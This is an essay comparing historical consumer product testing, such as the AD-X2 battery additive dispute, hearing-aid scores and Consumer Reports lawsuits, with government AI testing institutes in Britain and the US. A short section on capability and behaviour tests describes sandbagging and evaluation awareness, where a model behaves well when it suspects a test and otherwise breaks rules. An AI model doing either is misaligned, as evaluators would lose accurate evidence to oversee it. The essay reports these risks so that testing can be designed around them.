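# What public product testing suggests for state evaluation of AI behaviour

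## Comparative product tests and state AI institutes

A comparative test puts several competing products through the same procedure and publishes the results by name. Consumer magazines, for example, print tables of washing machines or car tyres that list each product's brand, measurements and verdict. Over the past century, government laboratories, foundations, subscribers' associations and industry-funded bodies have run such tests. Manufacturers have responded by improving their products, by complaining and suing, and occasionally by designing products to do well in the test. Since 2024, government bodies in the United States and Britain have published test results on named artificial intelligence (AI) models. They face many of the same choices as the older product testers, with far less experience.

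### Why buyers cannot judge for themselves

A shopper can see a refrigerator's colour and measure its width, but cannot learn its running cost in the shop, or even at home after buying it. *Product Testing and the Consumer's Right to Know* (Kaplan, 1965) described a model that cost $1.25 a month more to operate than another, or $150 over ten years. Measuring how well a refrigerator keeps its temperature required trained engineers and equipment that Kaplan, technical director of Consumers Union, the American association that publishes *Consumer Reports*, put at more than $100,000. It also takes a laboratory to establish the risk of electric shock before a buyer is hurt.

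Reliability is hard to judge from a single machine. Consumers Union collected replies from 76,000 homes about 12 brands of washing machine bought in the previous eight years. In the worst brand, 76 per cent of machines had needed service, compared with 45 per cent in the best. An owner whose machine broke down could not tell whether the brand was bad or they had been unlucky. Price was little help, since Kaplan's testers found expensive products that did poorly. Kaplan spoke for an organisation that sold test results and had some reason to portray shoppers as helpless, but his examples do not depend on his rhetoric. Twelve years later, Scientific American's *Product Technology and the Consumer* still described buyers who wanted to compare safety and energy use as "largely in the dark".

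Publishing test results is meant to help buyers directly and put indirect pressure on manufacturers. Suppose a manufacturer could cut a refrigerator's running cost by spending $10 more to make it. If buyers cannot see the saving, they will choose the cheaper machine, and the manufacturer has no reason to spend the money. With a published table, better manufacturers can charge for the improvement and worse ones lose sales. This works only if enough buyers act on the table and the test measures something that matters in use. How strongly manufacturers respond is an empirical question. When the US government was considering its own programme to publish performance information, the National Bureau of Standards reviewed the economic literature in 1980. Its questions included how labelling would affect manufacturers and whether industry would support it.

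The same pressure can backfire because it rewards test scores. Test-specific design means changing a product so that its score improves more than its performance in ordinary use. A defeat device goes further by detecting a test and making the product behave differently during it.

### The complaint of 1927

The demand for published product tests grew out of a quarrel over tests that the US government was already running. In the early 1920s the government bought about $250 million worth of supplies a year. The National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory that became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, wrote specifications for many of them. *The Tide of Commerce and Industry*, a chapter of the Bureau's official history, records that fire hose had to contain 75 per cent new rubber and glass tumblers had to withstand six hours in boiling water.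 Government purchasing officers could reject goods that fell short, a protection householders lacked when they bought the same products.

Stuart Chase, an economist, and Frederick Schlink, an engineer who had been technical assistant to the Bureau's director, attacked this arrangement in a series of magazine articles and then in a book, *Your Money's Worth* (1927). According to NIST's *The Time of the Great Depression*, a later chapter of the same history, they estimated that the Bureau saved the government more than $100 million a year on a budget of $2 million. They thought the public would save at least $1 billion if the Bureau released its results in a form that consumers could use. Both figures are campaigners' estimates, and the first would equal two-fifths of what the government was spending on supplies. Their objection in principle, that taxpayers had paid for the tests but could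 not see the results, did not depend on these figures.

The Bureau argued that releasing results on competing products by name would "promote commercial injustice". Chase and Schlink thought a tax-funded agency had no business making this argument, but it is stronger than they allowed, since a test of too few samples, or of the wrong property, can take sales from a firm that has done nothing wrong. Withholding results, however, is unfair to the firm with the better product. The Bureau also thought that a government laboratory for consumer goods in general would be impossibly large. It continued to test proprietary products only when another agency asked, either as a regulator, such as the Federal Trade Commission, or as a prospective purchaser, and to avoid brand names in what it published for the general public. NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome* describes this practice.

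Chase and Schlink had urged readers to get the files opened through Congress, but their book led instead to a private tester. The book sold very well, and the two founded Consumers' Research, whose bulletin had 42,000 subscribers by 1932, according to History Matters' *100,000,000 Guinea Pigs*. Time's *Guinea Pigs' Friends* reports that the organization checked the advertised claims of trademarked products in the laboratory and sold the findings, graded as recommended, intermediate or not recommended. Consumers Union, founded in 1936, adopted the idea.

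### Who founds and pays the tester

Taxes pay for a state laboratory, as they did for the Bureau, so it does not need the makers' money. But the makers can complain to officials with power over it. In 1925, after complaints from industry, the Comptroller General told the Bureau that it had no right to manufacture optical glass for the Navy and that funds for the work would be withheld. The Bureau had to justify the work before it received the money.

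Some governments have preferred to found a testing organisation and let it operate independently. The best-known example is Stiftung Warentest, a foundation that the West German government set up in 1964. A foundation of this kind has public funding, but its own management runs the tests. Other testers are member-funded associations, in which subscribers pay for the tests and use the results. Consumers Union, for example, had more than 900,000 paying supporters when Kaplan spoke. Such an association does not answer to a minister, but it has to cover its legal costs from the same subscriptions and test what subscribers want to read about.

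The last type is the industry-funded institute, whose interest in the results depends largely on which industry pays. Car insurers, who gain when cars injure fewer people, fund crash tests in the United States through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. A laboratory funded by carmakers would have a different interest.

Real bodies can mix these arrangements. From the early 1920s the Bureau took in "research associates", specialists who worked in its laboratories while outside organisations paid their salaries. By 1925 there were 61, most of them backed by trade associations. The Bureau published their results for everyone, but Schlink still attacked the scheme for using public resources to serve industry.

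### The decisions every tester makes

Whoever pays, the tester has to settle the same practical matters, usually before it has measured anything.

- How does it obtain samples? Anonymous purchase means buying them in ordinary shops so that the maker cannot choose or prepare them. Consumers Union once bought 32 cars, and Kaplan reported that all 32 gave trouble within a few thousand miles. Door handles fell off and engines leaked oil. A manufacturer lending cars for a test would presumably have seen to the door handles first.
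- Who writes the protocol? The protocol is the written procedure of a test: which samples, what conditions, what measurements, what scoring. Makers often know most about how a product works and fails, and they also have most to gain from a lenient procedure.
- Do the results name brands? Without names a shopper can do little with them. With names, every error has a victim.
- Does the maker get a hearing first? Advance notice to the maker means showing a manufacturer the findings before publication so that it can correct or contest them. This catches mistakes. It also gives a company time to bring in its lawyers or its friends in the legislature.
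- How does the tester correct errors? It may retest, withdraw a rating or print a notice, and few of those who acted on the first table will see the notice.
- Who can stop publication? Depending on the tester it may be a minister, a court, a funder, or the maker itself if the tester signed an agreement in return for access.

### What a state AI institute is

A state AI institute is a government body that tests AI models and advises the state, but usually cannot license or ban the models. These models are programs trained on very large amounts of text and other data. They answer requests in ordinary language and can carry out tasks on a computer when other software gives them the tools. The institute is most like the state laboratory among the four types of tester.

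The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, as part of what is now the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. Its mission is to give governments evidence about the safety of advanced AI. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, then its director and chief technology officer, counted 16 models tested in the first twelve months. The total had passed 30 by the end of 2025, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). Ilott and Leung stressed that the tests are not "government safety certificates", that the institute never endorses a model as safe, and that it cannot publish all its results because many contain sensitive material. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that the tests cannot serve as certificates because the methods are still too new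 to support an assurance that a system is safe. At its first anniversary, the institute worked with companies by agreement, and the government planned to give it a statutory basis.

The American body has changed its name more often. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, and served as a testing ground for new models under President Biden (Axios, *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, 2025). In June 2025 the Department of Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rather than the name in the Axios headline. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already explained the idea at an awards ceremony, where he said that people want somewhere to ask whether anyone has checked a model, "and we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). In September 2026 President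 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", and CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies had yet to follow the order. Most of the center's evaluations of named models came out under the name CAISI, which remains more convenient.

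Its remit, as listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattack and biological weapons, and assessments of both American and "adversary" systems. It also includes guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and working for American dominance of international standards. A tester with those duties has a stake in how American products compare with foreign ones, much as an industry-funded institute has a stake in its industry. UK AISI has a different weakness, which is its reliance on developers. It describes itself as a constructive partner to them, and much of what it needs from them is not on public sale: models before release, versions with the safeguards switched off, and technical discussions with the companies' own testers.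 It could use anonymous purchase only for its work on models already open to the public.

### Capability and behaviour

A capability finding is a result about the hardest tasks an AI model can complete. For example, testers might hide a short piece of text called a "flag" in a target computer system and see whether the model can break in and retrieve it. A behavioural finding is a result about what a model tends to do, such as refuse, deceive, break rules or repeat false claims. For example, a test might find that a model told not to open a certain folder opens it in 4 runs out of 100.

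Capability and behaviour call for different tests. In a capability test, the tester tries to find the most a model can do and may use every available aid, including better-worded requests, extra training, added software tools and the removal of safeguards. One genuine success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the tester did not try hard enough. A behavioural test measures how often a model does something under stated conditions, and these aids would change the behaviour being measured. For example, testing a version without safeguards can reveal what dangerous knowledge a model holds, but not how often the product on sale refuses dangerous requests.

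Measuring how often a model lapses takes many runs, because it can respond differently each time it receives the same request. If a lapse occurs in 2 per cent of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that 50 runs show no lapse is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent. A tester needs about 150 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the lapse at least once. Ranking models is harder still, because chance could easily produce a gap such as 4 lapses in 100 runs for one model and 8 in 100 for another. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a model by hand, usually tries each scenario only once. A single try can show that a lapse is possible but gives very little information about its rate. In its guidance, NIST argues that evaluators should use an explicit statistical model when they analyse such results.

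Each figure also depends on the test configuration, meaning the exact version, settings, tools and safeguards with which the tester ran the model. Test conditions affect results for ordinary products too. One of Kaplan's refrigerators held about 39°F in a 70°F kitchen, but its ice cubes melted in the heat of the Deep South. Results for an AI model depend on many more conditions. The temperature setting makes its output more or less predictable, and access to web search or other software can change what it does. The developer may also update the model after release, so the version a reader uses in March may differ from the one an institute tested in January.

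Scoring is also difficult because deciding whether an answer was deceptive takes judgement, unlike reading a refrigerator's temperature or checking whether a hidden flag was found. The AI Security Institute has human experts score some answers and another language model score others against a written rubric. It checks the automatic scores against the experts' because the scoring model may have its own biases.

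Finally, an AI model may be able to tell, or tend to suspect, that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The effect can resemble that of a defeat device, which is designed deliberately, but a model may acquire evaluation awareness in training without anyone intending it. Beaumont reports that UK AISI has been experimenting with ways to detect "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability during a test. Sandbagging causes a capability test to underestimate the model's ability. In a behavioural test, a model may follow a rule because it suspects a test, then break it in ordinary use. Repeating the test does not solve this, since every run may contain the same signs that it is a test.

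## US government tests of named products: a battery additive, hearing aids and the duty to hear the maker first

The National Bureau of Standards kept brand names out of its publications partly to avoid disputes with manufacturers, but this policy helped cause the worst dispute in its history.

### A brand among the battery additives

A lead-acid car battery holds lead plates in dilute sulfuric acid. As the battery discharges, fine crystals of lead sulfate form on the plates, and charging converts them back. If a discharged battery stands for months, the crystals grow and harden and the battery becomes difficult to charge, a condition called sulfation. From about 1915 firms sold powders and liquids that they claimed would prevent or reverse it. The Bureau began testing these additives in 1919 and never found one that helped. Many were mixtures of magnesium sulfate (Epsom salt) and sodium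 sulfate (Glauber's salt). In 1931 the Bureau dismissed the whole class in a leaflet, Letter Circular 302, without naming a product.

Jess Ritchie, a former bulldozer operator from Oakland, California, was selling a battery additive called AD-X2 by 1948. His consultant, Merle Randall, a distinguished retired professor of chemistry, told the Bureau that AD-X2 consisted of the same two salts but worked differently from an ordinary mixture of them. Ritchie wanted the Bureau to test it and exempt it from the leaflet. The Bureau refused, since it did not test products for private firms and believed it already knew the answer. NIST's official history points out that this position was weak, because when a laboratory condemns a whole class of products, any maker can reply that his own is different.

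George Vinal, the Bureau's battery chief, then tested AD-X2 anyway, on two batteries in January 1949, and told nobody outside the Bureau. That June he answered an inquiry from the National Better Business Bureau, a business-funded body that policed advertising, as though he had run no test. In 1950, after longer tests, the Bureau let the National Better Business Bureau print a statement that AD-X2 was essentially like other such mixtures and that none of them helped, and some 50,000 copies went out. Several magazines sided with Ritchie, the small manufacturer, and his sales rose sharply. They then fell from $75,000 in the first quarter of 1951 to $40,000 in the last, after the Bureau published a full technical circular.

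The National Bureau of Standards was partly responsible for the publicity about AD-X2, because it had authorised a private organisation to name the brand. Its *Report on Battery Additives* (1953) blamed Ritchie, saying he had forced the Bureau to tell the truth by claiming that nobody had tested AD-X2. The Bureau's own circular, which contained the measurements, identified the products only by code, but this gave Ritchie little protection. According to NIST's history, any interested reader could easily work out which mixture was AD-X2.

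### The test of June 1952

Ritchie asked his distributors to write to their senators, and in the second half of 1951 the Bureau received letters from 28 senators and one congressman. Allen Astin, the new director, decided to settle the matter with a test based on Ritchie's own procedure. He wrote to Ritchie in May 1952 that if the test failed to show the product was useful, he would expect Ritchie to accept that nobody had been able to demonstrate its value.

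The Bureau obtained 25 heavy-duty batteries that had been in storage for about four years. A workshop chosen by Ritchie opened them, and the inspection eliminated nine with damaged plates or terminals. The remaining 16 made 32 six-volt batteries, all of which Ritchie approved. The Bureau wanted to charge the batteries first so that it could pair those that performed similarly, but Ritchie's procedure ruled out charging before treatment. The Bureau therefore used a table of random numbers to decide which half would receive AD-X2.

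Astin added the powder himself, with one helper from outside the battery laboratory, and only he knew which batteries contained it. The staff took no readings before charging began, because a change between the first and second readings might have revealed which batteries were treated. Nine judges, including Ritchie, later compared plates from dismantled batteries without knowing which had been treated.

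The batteries stood in pairs, called trays. In ten trays, either both batteries had the additive or neither did. The treated batteries in this group delivered about 5 watt-hours more than the untreated ones, but the standard error was 12, so the gap could easily be chance. In six other trays, only one battery had the additive, and the untreated batteries delivered less than 1 watt-hour more, again well within chance. At 300 amperes, roughly the current needed to start a car, the untreated batteries delivered 5.9 watt-hours more in the first group and 7.2 more in the second, and this difference was statistically significant. The judges could not reliably tell treated plates from untreated ones.

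One calculation in the National Bureau of Standards report shows why random assignment mattered. The density of the acid rises as a battery charges. In the ten trays that held only treated or only untreated batteries, it rose by an average of 0.214 in the untreated batteries and 0.198 in the treated ones. There are 252 ways to divide ten trays into two groups of five, and only 7 of them give the "untreated" group a total at least as high as the real one. If the trays were assigned at random and the additive had no effect, such a result would occur by chance 7 times in 252, or about 3 per cent of the time. This is modest evidence that the additive did slight harm rather than good.

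Ritchie rejected the results. His procedure had called for drawing off acid and adding water whenever a cell's density passed 1.280. The Bureau objected that AD-X2 itself raised the density, so treated cells would get extra water and the comparison would be unfair. Days before the test, the two sides discussed a limit of 1.325, with the same adjustment for every cell on a charging line. Astin thought they had agreed, but nobody wrote it down. Ritchie later denied agreeing, called the change "ruinous" and listed nine other changes. The Bureau replied that his representative had watched throughout and never asked it to stop. But the Bureau had changed Ritchie's protocol without a signed agreement.

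His broader objection was that a laboratory could not reproduce years of use. AD-X2 had many satisfied customers, including fleet operators and military battery technicians. Astin answered that a slow charge revives many sulfated batteries with or without a powder, and that none of these customers had left half their batteries untreated for comparison. The packet also included good instructions for cleaning the battery's top and terminals, and recommended slow charging. Customers may well have credited the powder with a recovery that had another cause.

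In July 1953 the Bureau put an additive into three of six cells in its own power supply and returned all six to service. Ten and a half years later, the treated cells averaged 3.5 per cent of the capacity of the untreated ones. Six cells is a very small sample, but unlike the June test, this was a long trial in ordinary service.

### The rival tests at MIT

The staff of the Senate Small Business Committee, who had taken up Ritchie's case, asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for independent tests. MIT professor Harold Weber led the tests. The Bureau declined to take part because it thought Ritchie's supporters would accept negative results more readily from MIT alone.

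On 18 December 1952 the committee issued a press release about the results, with a commentary by Keith Laidler, a chemist who had advised Ritchie and now advised the committee. Laidler wrote that the MIT tests showed "beyond reasonable doubt" that AD-X2 was valuable. The MIT report's conclusions were much weaker. James Beattie, a member of Weber's team, had written that AD-X2 certainly affected a battery but that he could not connect the effect with any benefit in normal use. The press release omitted his comment.

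Weber's team had used very dilute acid, like that in an almost flat battery. The Bureau repeated the work and could confirm only one of the eight reported effects: treated cells gave off smaller bubbles while charging. It also found that treated batteries delivered slightly more charge when the acid was very weak and the discharge slow. A plain mixture of the two salts had the same effect, which undermined Laidler's suggestion that some impurity in AD-X2 acted as a catalyst.

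The two laboratories were largely answering different questions. MIT tested whether AD-X2 changes a battery at all, which it does under unusual conditions, while the Bureau tested whether it helps a motorist. Weber himself told the Senate in June 1953 that his experiments could not establish whether the product was commercially useful.

### Weeks, Astin and the scientists

By then the dispute had become political. On 24 February 1953 the Post Office, relying on the Bureau's tests, declared Ritchie's mail-order business fraudulent and began returning his mail to its senders. Sinclair Weeks, Secretary of Commerce in the new Eisenhower administration, oversaw the Bureau. He asked for the order to be lifted, and the Postmaster General suspended it after three days. Weeks was a businessman and a director of a company where an old battery had revived after treatment with AD-X2.

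On 24 March an assistant secretary told Astin that Weeks wanted his resignation. A week later Weeks told the Senate committee that the Bureau had not been objective enough, because "they discount entirely the play of the market place". Repeat orders show that customers believe a product works, but these customers had no untreated batteries to check that belief against. So Weeks was wrong if he meant that sales are evidence that a product works.

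Weeks also made a better argument in his testimony. He said the Bureau was supposed neither to approve nor to condemn products, yet its findings could end a firm's advertising and cut off its mail. If the Bureau made a mistake, he argued, a small business would face the whole power of the federal government, probably without the money to hire its own experts. Senator Homer Ferguson pressed Astin on the same point and suggested that the Bureau had become a regulator by accident. Astin replied that it was a fact-finding organisation and left regulation to others. The Bureau had no legal power to regulate, but other agencies were using its reports to try to put Ritchie out of business.

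Martin (2025), a historian of science at Durham University, compares the affair with more recent political interference in research. In a separate article, Martin describes how dozens of scientific organisations censured Weeks. History Today's *AD-X2* reports that staff arriving at the Bureau on 3 April found two dozen carnations at the gates, with a card "in memory of" Astin and the Bureau's traditions. As many as 400 staff threatened to leave. Many of the Bureau's staff worked on weapons, and its head of ordnance warned that losing them would set back the country's guided missile programme. Weeks also needed the National Academy of Sciences to review the battery work, and the Academy's president refused to organise a review unless Astin stayed at least temporarily.

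Weeks backed down on 17 April, the day before the resignation was due to take effect. APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024) commemorates Astin's speech on 1 May to some 500 physicists about the Bureau's values. In August Weeks reinstated him permanently. The Academy's committee reported that autumn. Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953) quoted its conclusion that the Bureau's tests were "excellent" and that the data supported the view that AD-X2 was "without merit".

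The Bureau's scientists had won the argument, but the public gained little. Weeks had withdrawn the Bureau's circular on additives, and as far as NIST's historian could establish, nobody ever lifted the ban. The detailed report of April 1953 was marked for release only by the Department of Commerce, and NIST, the Bureau's successor and now the home of CAISI, did not approve it for public release until October 2015. A second committee recommended that the Secretary of Commerce share responsibility for policy on commercial product tests, so that the Bureau could keep to science. The Bureau eventually stopped testing commercial products.

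The Academy's verdict did not settle the legal case either. The Federal Trade Commission charged Ritchie with false advertising in March 1954 and took evidence in 103 sessions around the country. Its hearing examiner ruled for Ritchie in November 1955 because he thought users' testimony balanced the scientific evidence. The full commission dismissed the complaint in May 1956. Ritchie then advertised AD-X2 as tested and approved by the government. The commission brought a second case over those claims and won in 1960.

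### Hearing aids and the secret scores

The Bureau also tested hearing aids for the Veterans Administration (VA), which bought them for former soldiers. This time the results were useful to the VA, and the dispute was over its refusal to share them.

Under a programme that began in 1955, manufacturers submitted samples with their bids and the Bureau measured properties such as distortion and background noise. The VA then combined these measurements into a single "quality point score" for each model. For each property, it subtracted the mean from each instrument's measurement and divided by the standard deviation, which put the properties on a common scale. It weighted the results by importance, averaged them across the three samples of each model and added them up. The VA used this total, together with the price and its research needs, to decide which models to buy.

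This kind of score depends partly on the competition, so the same hearing aid would do worse in a year with stronger rivals. It also depends on the weights, which a group of consulting audiologists and physicists approved, according to a later National Bureau of Standards report for a year in which 123 models arrived.

The VA gave each manufacturer the raw scores of only its own models. In September 1967, soon after the Freedom of Information Act took effect, Consumers Union asked for the raw scores, the quality point scores and the formula. The VA refused, and Consumers Union sued. The case went to Thomas Croake, a federal district judge in New York.

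Croake (1969), in *Consumers Union of US, Inc. v. Veterans Admin*, held that none of the Act's exemptions covered the records. The VA could not treat the results as confidential information from the manufacturers, because they had supplied only the hearing aids and the government had produced the data at public expense. The fact that the samples were free did not change this. Croake decided that a court could still refuse to order disclosure of the records if the agency proved that releasing them would do significantly more harm than good.

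The VA's main argument was that buyers would misread the scores. A shopper might assume that the top-ranked model was the best one for them, even though different kinds of hearing loss need different aids and veterans' hearing problems differ from those of other people. A salesman might present a high score as a government recommendation. Croake accepted this argument for the quality point scores. He thought an explanation printed beside them would reduce the danger but not remove it, and he saw no demonstrated benefit from releasing them. He rejected the argument for the raw scores, which most laymen would not understand but professionals could use. The public could therefore have the raw scores but not the quality point scores, and an organisation such as Consumers Union could interpret the raw scores for its readers.

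The VA argued that if manufacturers knew the weights in the scoring formula, they would build "government-type" hearing aids to suit them, and the VA would lose the variety it wanted. Croake allowed the VA to keep the formula secret because of this danger of test-specific design. The manufacturers already had the test methods, which came with the invitation to bid, so only the scoring was secret.

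Croake was less impressed by the claim that publicity would drive companies away. The VA had no concrete evidence that manufacturers would submit fewer models, and if they did, it could buy its own samples for a five-figure sum. He ordered the release of only the raw scores for 1968. Consumers Union appealed the rest of the decision.

### Section 6(b): hearing the maker first

Ritchie had complained that the government condemned his product "without the benefit of trial". In 1972 Congress gave manufacturers something like a right of reply when it created the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates about 15,000 types of product, from cribs to power tools. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act applies when the Commission wants to release information that would let the public readily identify a product's maker. Its current text, in the U.S. Code's *Public disclosure of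 information*, sets out the following procedure.

1. At least 15 days before release, the Commission notifies the maker, as far as practicable, and sends it a summary of the information.
2. The maker has a reasonable opportunity to comment. If it asks, the Commission must publish its comments, or a summary of them, with the information.
3. The Commission takes "reasonable steps" to make sure that the information is accurate, and that releasing it is fair in the circumstances and reasonably related to the purposes of the Act.
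4. If the maker says a document is inaccurate and the Commission still intends to release it, the maker gets at least five more days' notice.
5. During that time the maker can ask a federal court to block the release, on the ground that the Commission failed to take the reasonable steps. If the Commission asks for a fast decision on grounds of public health and safety, the court must rule within 30 days.
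6. If the Commission finds that it has published something inaccurate or misleading that reflects badly on a product's safety or a firm's practices, it must take reasonable steps to retract it in an equivalent manner.

The Commission can shorten the waiting periods by publishing a finding that public health and safety require it. The periods do not apply if the Commission has gone to court over an imminently hazardous product, if it has reasonable cause to believe that a product breaks a safety rule, or if the information concerns a rulemaking or a formal proceeding.

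Reports that companies themselves file about possible defects have extra protection. The Commission generally cannot release them until it issues a complaint or accepts a settlement, unless the company consents or the Commission makes a public health finding.

The original section already provided for notice, comment and retraction. Congress added the second notice and the right to sue in 1981, after complaints that the Commission was "regulating by press release". In 2008 it cut the first notice period from 30 days to 15 and the second from 10 days to 5. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the section also covers Freedom of Information Act requests, so a journalist who asks for records naming a manufacturer has to wait while the Commission follows the same procedure.

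The fear behind these rules applies well beyond one agency. *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies* (1973), by the law professor Ernest Gellhorn, examines how an official announcement can punish a firm before any hearing has established the facts. Nathan Cortez returned to the subject in 2011, when agencies could publish instantly online. The same problem arises in German law on state warnings.

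### Does it protect accuracy or delay warnings?

Critics of section 6(b) most often cite the Rock 'n Play, Fisher-Price's inclined sleeper for babies. The Commission knew of deaths linked to it but issued only a general warning about "inclined sleep products", which was little use to parents who did not know whether they owned one. According to *Delay and Secrecy* (Gregg, 2019), a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, Commission staff accidentally sent Consumer Reports unredacted data showing at least 19 deaths connected with the product. The Commission and Fisher-Price named the sleeper the day before the magazine published its findings, and the company recalled it four days after publication.

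The Commission itself complained about the burden in a 2017 report on information requests. It said that many manufacturers send extensive objections, that its staff must answer each one, and that a firm can ask for a new notice every time the same information goes out. Elliot Kaye, one of the commissioners, told Congress in 2019 that "people die because of Section 6(b)". Gregg adds that the agencies responsible for drugs and car safety have no comparable duty, and calls for Section 6(b) to be repealed.

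Mintz's *Consumer Product Safety Act, Section 6(b)* (2020), a document on an American law firm's website, defends the section. It argues that the Commission makes every decision about release and can shorten the notice whenever safety requires, so the agency is to blame for any delay. It also refers to unnamed past cases in which mistaken government disclosures destroyed the market for a product.

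Its strongest argument is that companies would be slower to report possible defects if every early suspicion became public. The law requires them to report even when they are unsure, and many of these reports turn out to involve no hazard. This is a good reason to protect company reports, but a weaker one for delaying the release of what the Commission has learned from its own tests or from hospitals.

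Gregg overstates the law when he describes the company's position as an effective veto and suggests that the Commission must go to court to overcome an objection. Under the statute, the company has to sue, and Mintz notes that companies rarely do. But the procedure can do harm even without lawsuits, because an agency with few staff can avoid weeks of correspondence by issuing a warning that names nobody, as Gregg says the Commission routinely does. In the sleeper case, the Commission could have published a health and safety finding and named the product sooner, but the statute made it easier to withhold the name, and the Commission did so.

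In February 2023 the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Information Disclosure Under Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act* (2023) proposed changes to the rules that implement the section. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Submits Comments to U.S. CPSC on Section 6b* (2023) supported the changes as a modest modernisation, but warned that they would leave the underlying restrictions in place. Only Congress can remove those restrictions, because they are in the statute.

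## Consumer Reports and its disputes with manufacturers

Consumers Union, which sued to obtain the Veterans Administration's hearing-aid scores, did not report to a minister, so an angry manufacturer could not lobby one the way Ritchie's supporters had. A company that disliked its rating in the association's magazine, *Consumer Reports*, could change the product or go to court.

### Rules for staying independent

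Since 1936 Consumers Union has tried to avoid taking money from the companies whose products it judges. *Consumer Reports Strengthens its Policies* (2007), a press release carried by The Auto Channel, sets out its main rules. Consumers Union accepts no outside advertising or free samples, and supports itself by selling its publications and services, with individual contributions and a few noncommercial grants. It also forbids companies to use its material in promotion, so a manufacturer cannot print a good rating on the box. If Consumers Union sold the right to quote its ratings, it would have a reason to give good ones.

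These rules are expensive to follow. *Consumer testing bodies fight to stay influential* (Jacobs, 2014) put Consumer Reports' annual budget at about $250 million, of which roughly a tenth went on testing. A single food test could cost $250,000 and require buying 350 chickens. The organisation bought its own car track in rural Connecticut in 1986 and runs most tests itself, although outside laboratories carried out 11 per cent in 2006.

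Consumers Union also limited its contact with government and industry to keep them from influencing its judgement, a policy that later contributed to its worst error.

### Bose and the meaning of actual malice

In May 1970 *Consumer Reports* reviewed the Bose 901, a new loudspeaker system that aimed eight of its nine component speakers at the wall to imitate the reflected sound of a concert hall. The reviewer, engineer Larry Seligson, found the sound dramatic but wrote that individual instruments "tended to wander about the room". Amar Bose, the company's founder and an MIT professor, thought this was physically impossible and went to the magazine's offices to hear it. *The Untold Story Behind the Bose CU Case* (Lander, 1984), an article largely sympathetic to Bose, reports that the magazine refused to repeat the demonstration. Bose's lawyer later told the U.S. Supreme Court that Seligson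 had promised to supply the recordings but never did. Without them, the company could not play the same music to its customers and show that the instruments did not wander.

Bose sued for product disparagement, which is roughly libel of goods. After a 19-day trial, a federal judge rejected most of its complaints but decided that "about the room" was false, because the sound moved only along the wall between the speakers. Seligson testified that he had meant movement along the wall. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc*, the judge found this testimony "impossible to believe" and concluded that Seligson had known the phrase was wrong. Bose won more than $210,000.

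To keep this award, Bose had to prove more than an error. The judge had classed it as a public figure, and under a 1964 Supreme Court decision, *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a public figure suing a publisher must prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The plaintiff must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not".

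An appeals court found no such proof and reversed the judgment. Six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices upheld the reversal in *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (1984). Seligson's later attempt to explain away his wording did not prove that he had seen the mistake when he wrote it. The Court also required appeal judges to weigh the evidence of actual malice themselves, so a publisher that loses at trial can have that evidence judged afresh.

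The ruling protects a tester who makes an honest mistake, but it did not show that the test was good. Lander points out that at least one of the listening "panels" in the review consisted of Seligson and an assistant. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press explains that the Court never directly decided whether the actual malice standard applies to criticism of a product, because Bose had not disputed that it did.

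### The Samurai rollover test

In 1988 Consumers Union tested the Suzuki Samurai, a small sport utility vehicle (SUV), against the Isuzu Trooper II and two Jeeps. A staff member had rolled the Samurai onto its side at 15 mph on a snowy gravel road while breaking it in. The standard handling test, the "long course", imitated a driver swerving left around an obstacle and straight back into lane. Two staff drivers took the Samurai through it 37 times without trouble, and both rated it at least as highly as its rivals. David Pittle, the technical director, who was not a test driver, then tried the course, and two wheels left the ground on his tenth run.

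Robert Knoll, the head of car testing, laid out a "short course" to reproduce Pittle's swerve. Drivers began the turn 50 feet from the obstacle instead of 60, and the obstacle stood three feet further left. The Samurai had outriggers, side supports that stop a tipping car from rolling over. The federal appeals court decision *Suzuki Motor Corporation v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc* (Ninth Circuit, 2003) describes what happened on this course.

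| Date in 1988 | Course | Driver | Result for the Samurai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Long | Kevin Sheehan | No tip-up in 16 runs |
| 20 April | Long | Rick Small | No tip-up in 21 runs |
| 20 April | Long | David Pittle | Tipped on run 10 |
| 26 April | Short | Fred Wood | Tipped on run 15 |
| 26 April | Short | Rick Small | Tipped on run 2 |
| 12 May | Short, new model with softer suspension | Rick Small | Tipped on run 5 |
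| 12 May | Short, new model with softer suspension | Fred Wood | Tipped on run 2 |

No other vehicle tipped on the short course. In July the magazine rated the Samurai "Not Acceptable" and warned that it "rolls over too easily".

Suzuki sued in 1996, after the magazine's anniversary issue repeated that the Samurai "easily rolls over in turns". The company sought $60 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki, Consumer Reports Settle Case*. Suzuki charged that Consumers Union had changed the course and kept driving until the car tipped. Ronald Denison, a former technician, testified that an editor had said after the clean runs, "If you can't find someone to roll this car, I will." An onlooker cheered when Pittle tipped the car, and Knoll later admitted he was relieved when it tipped on the short course. Suzuki also alleged a financial motive, because Consumers Union had borrowed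 heavily for a new headquarters and later used the Samurai in fundraising letters.

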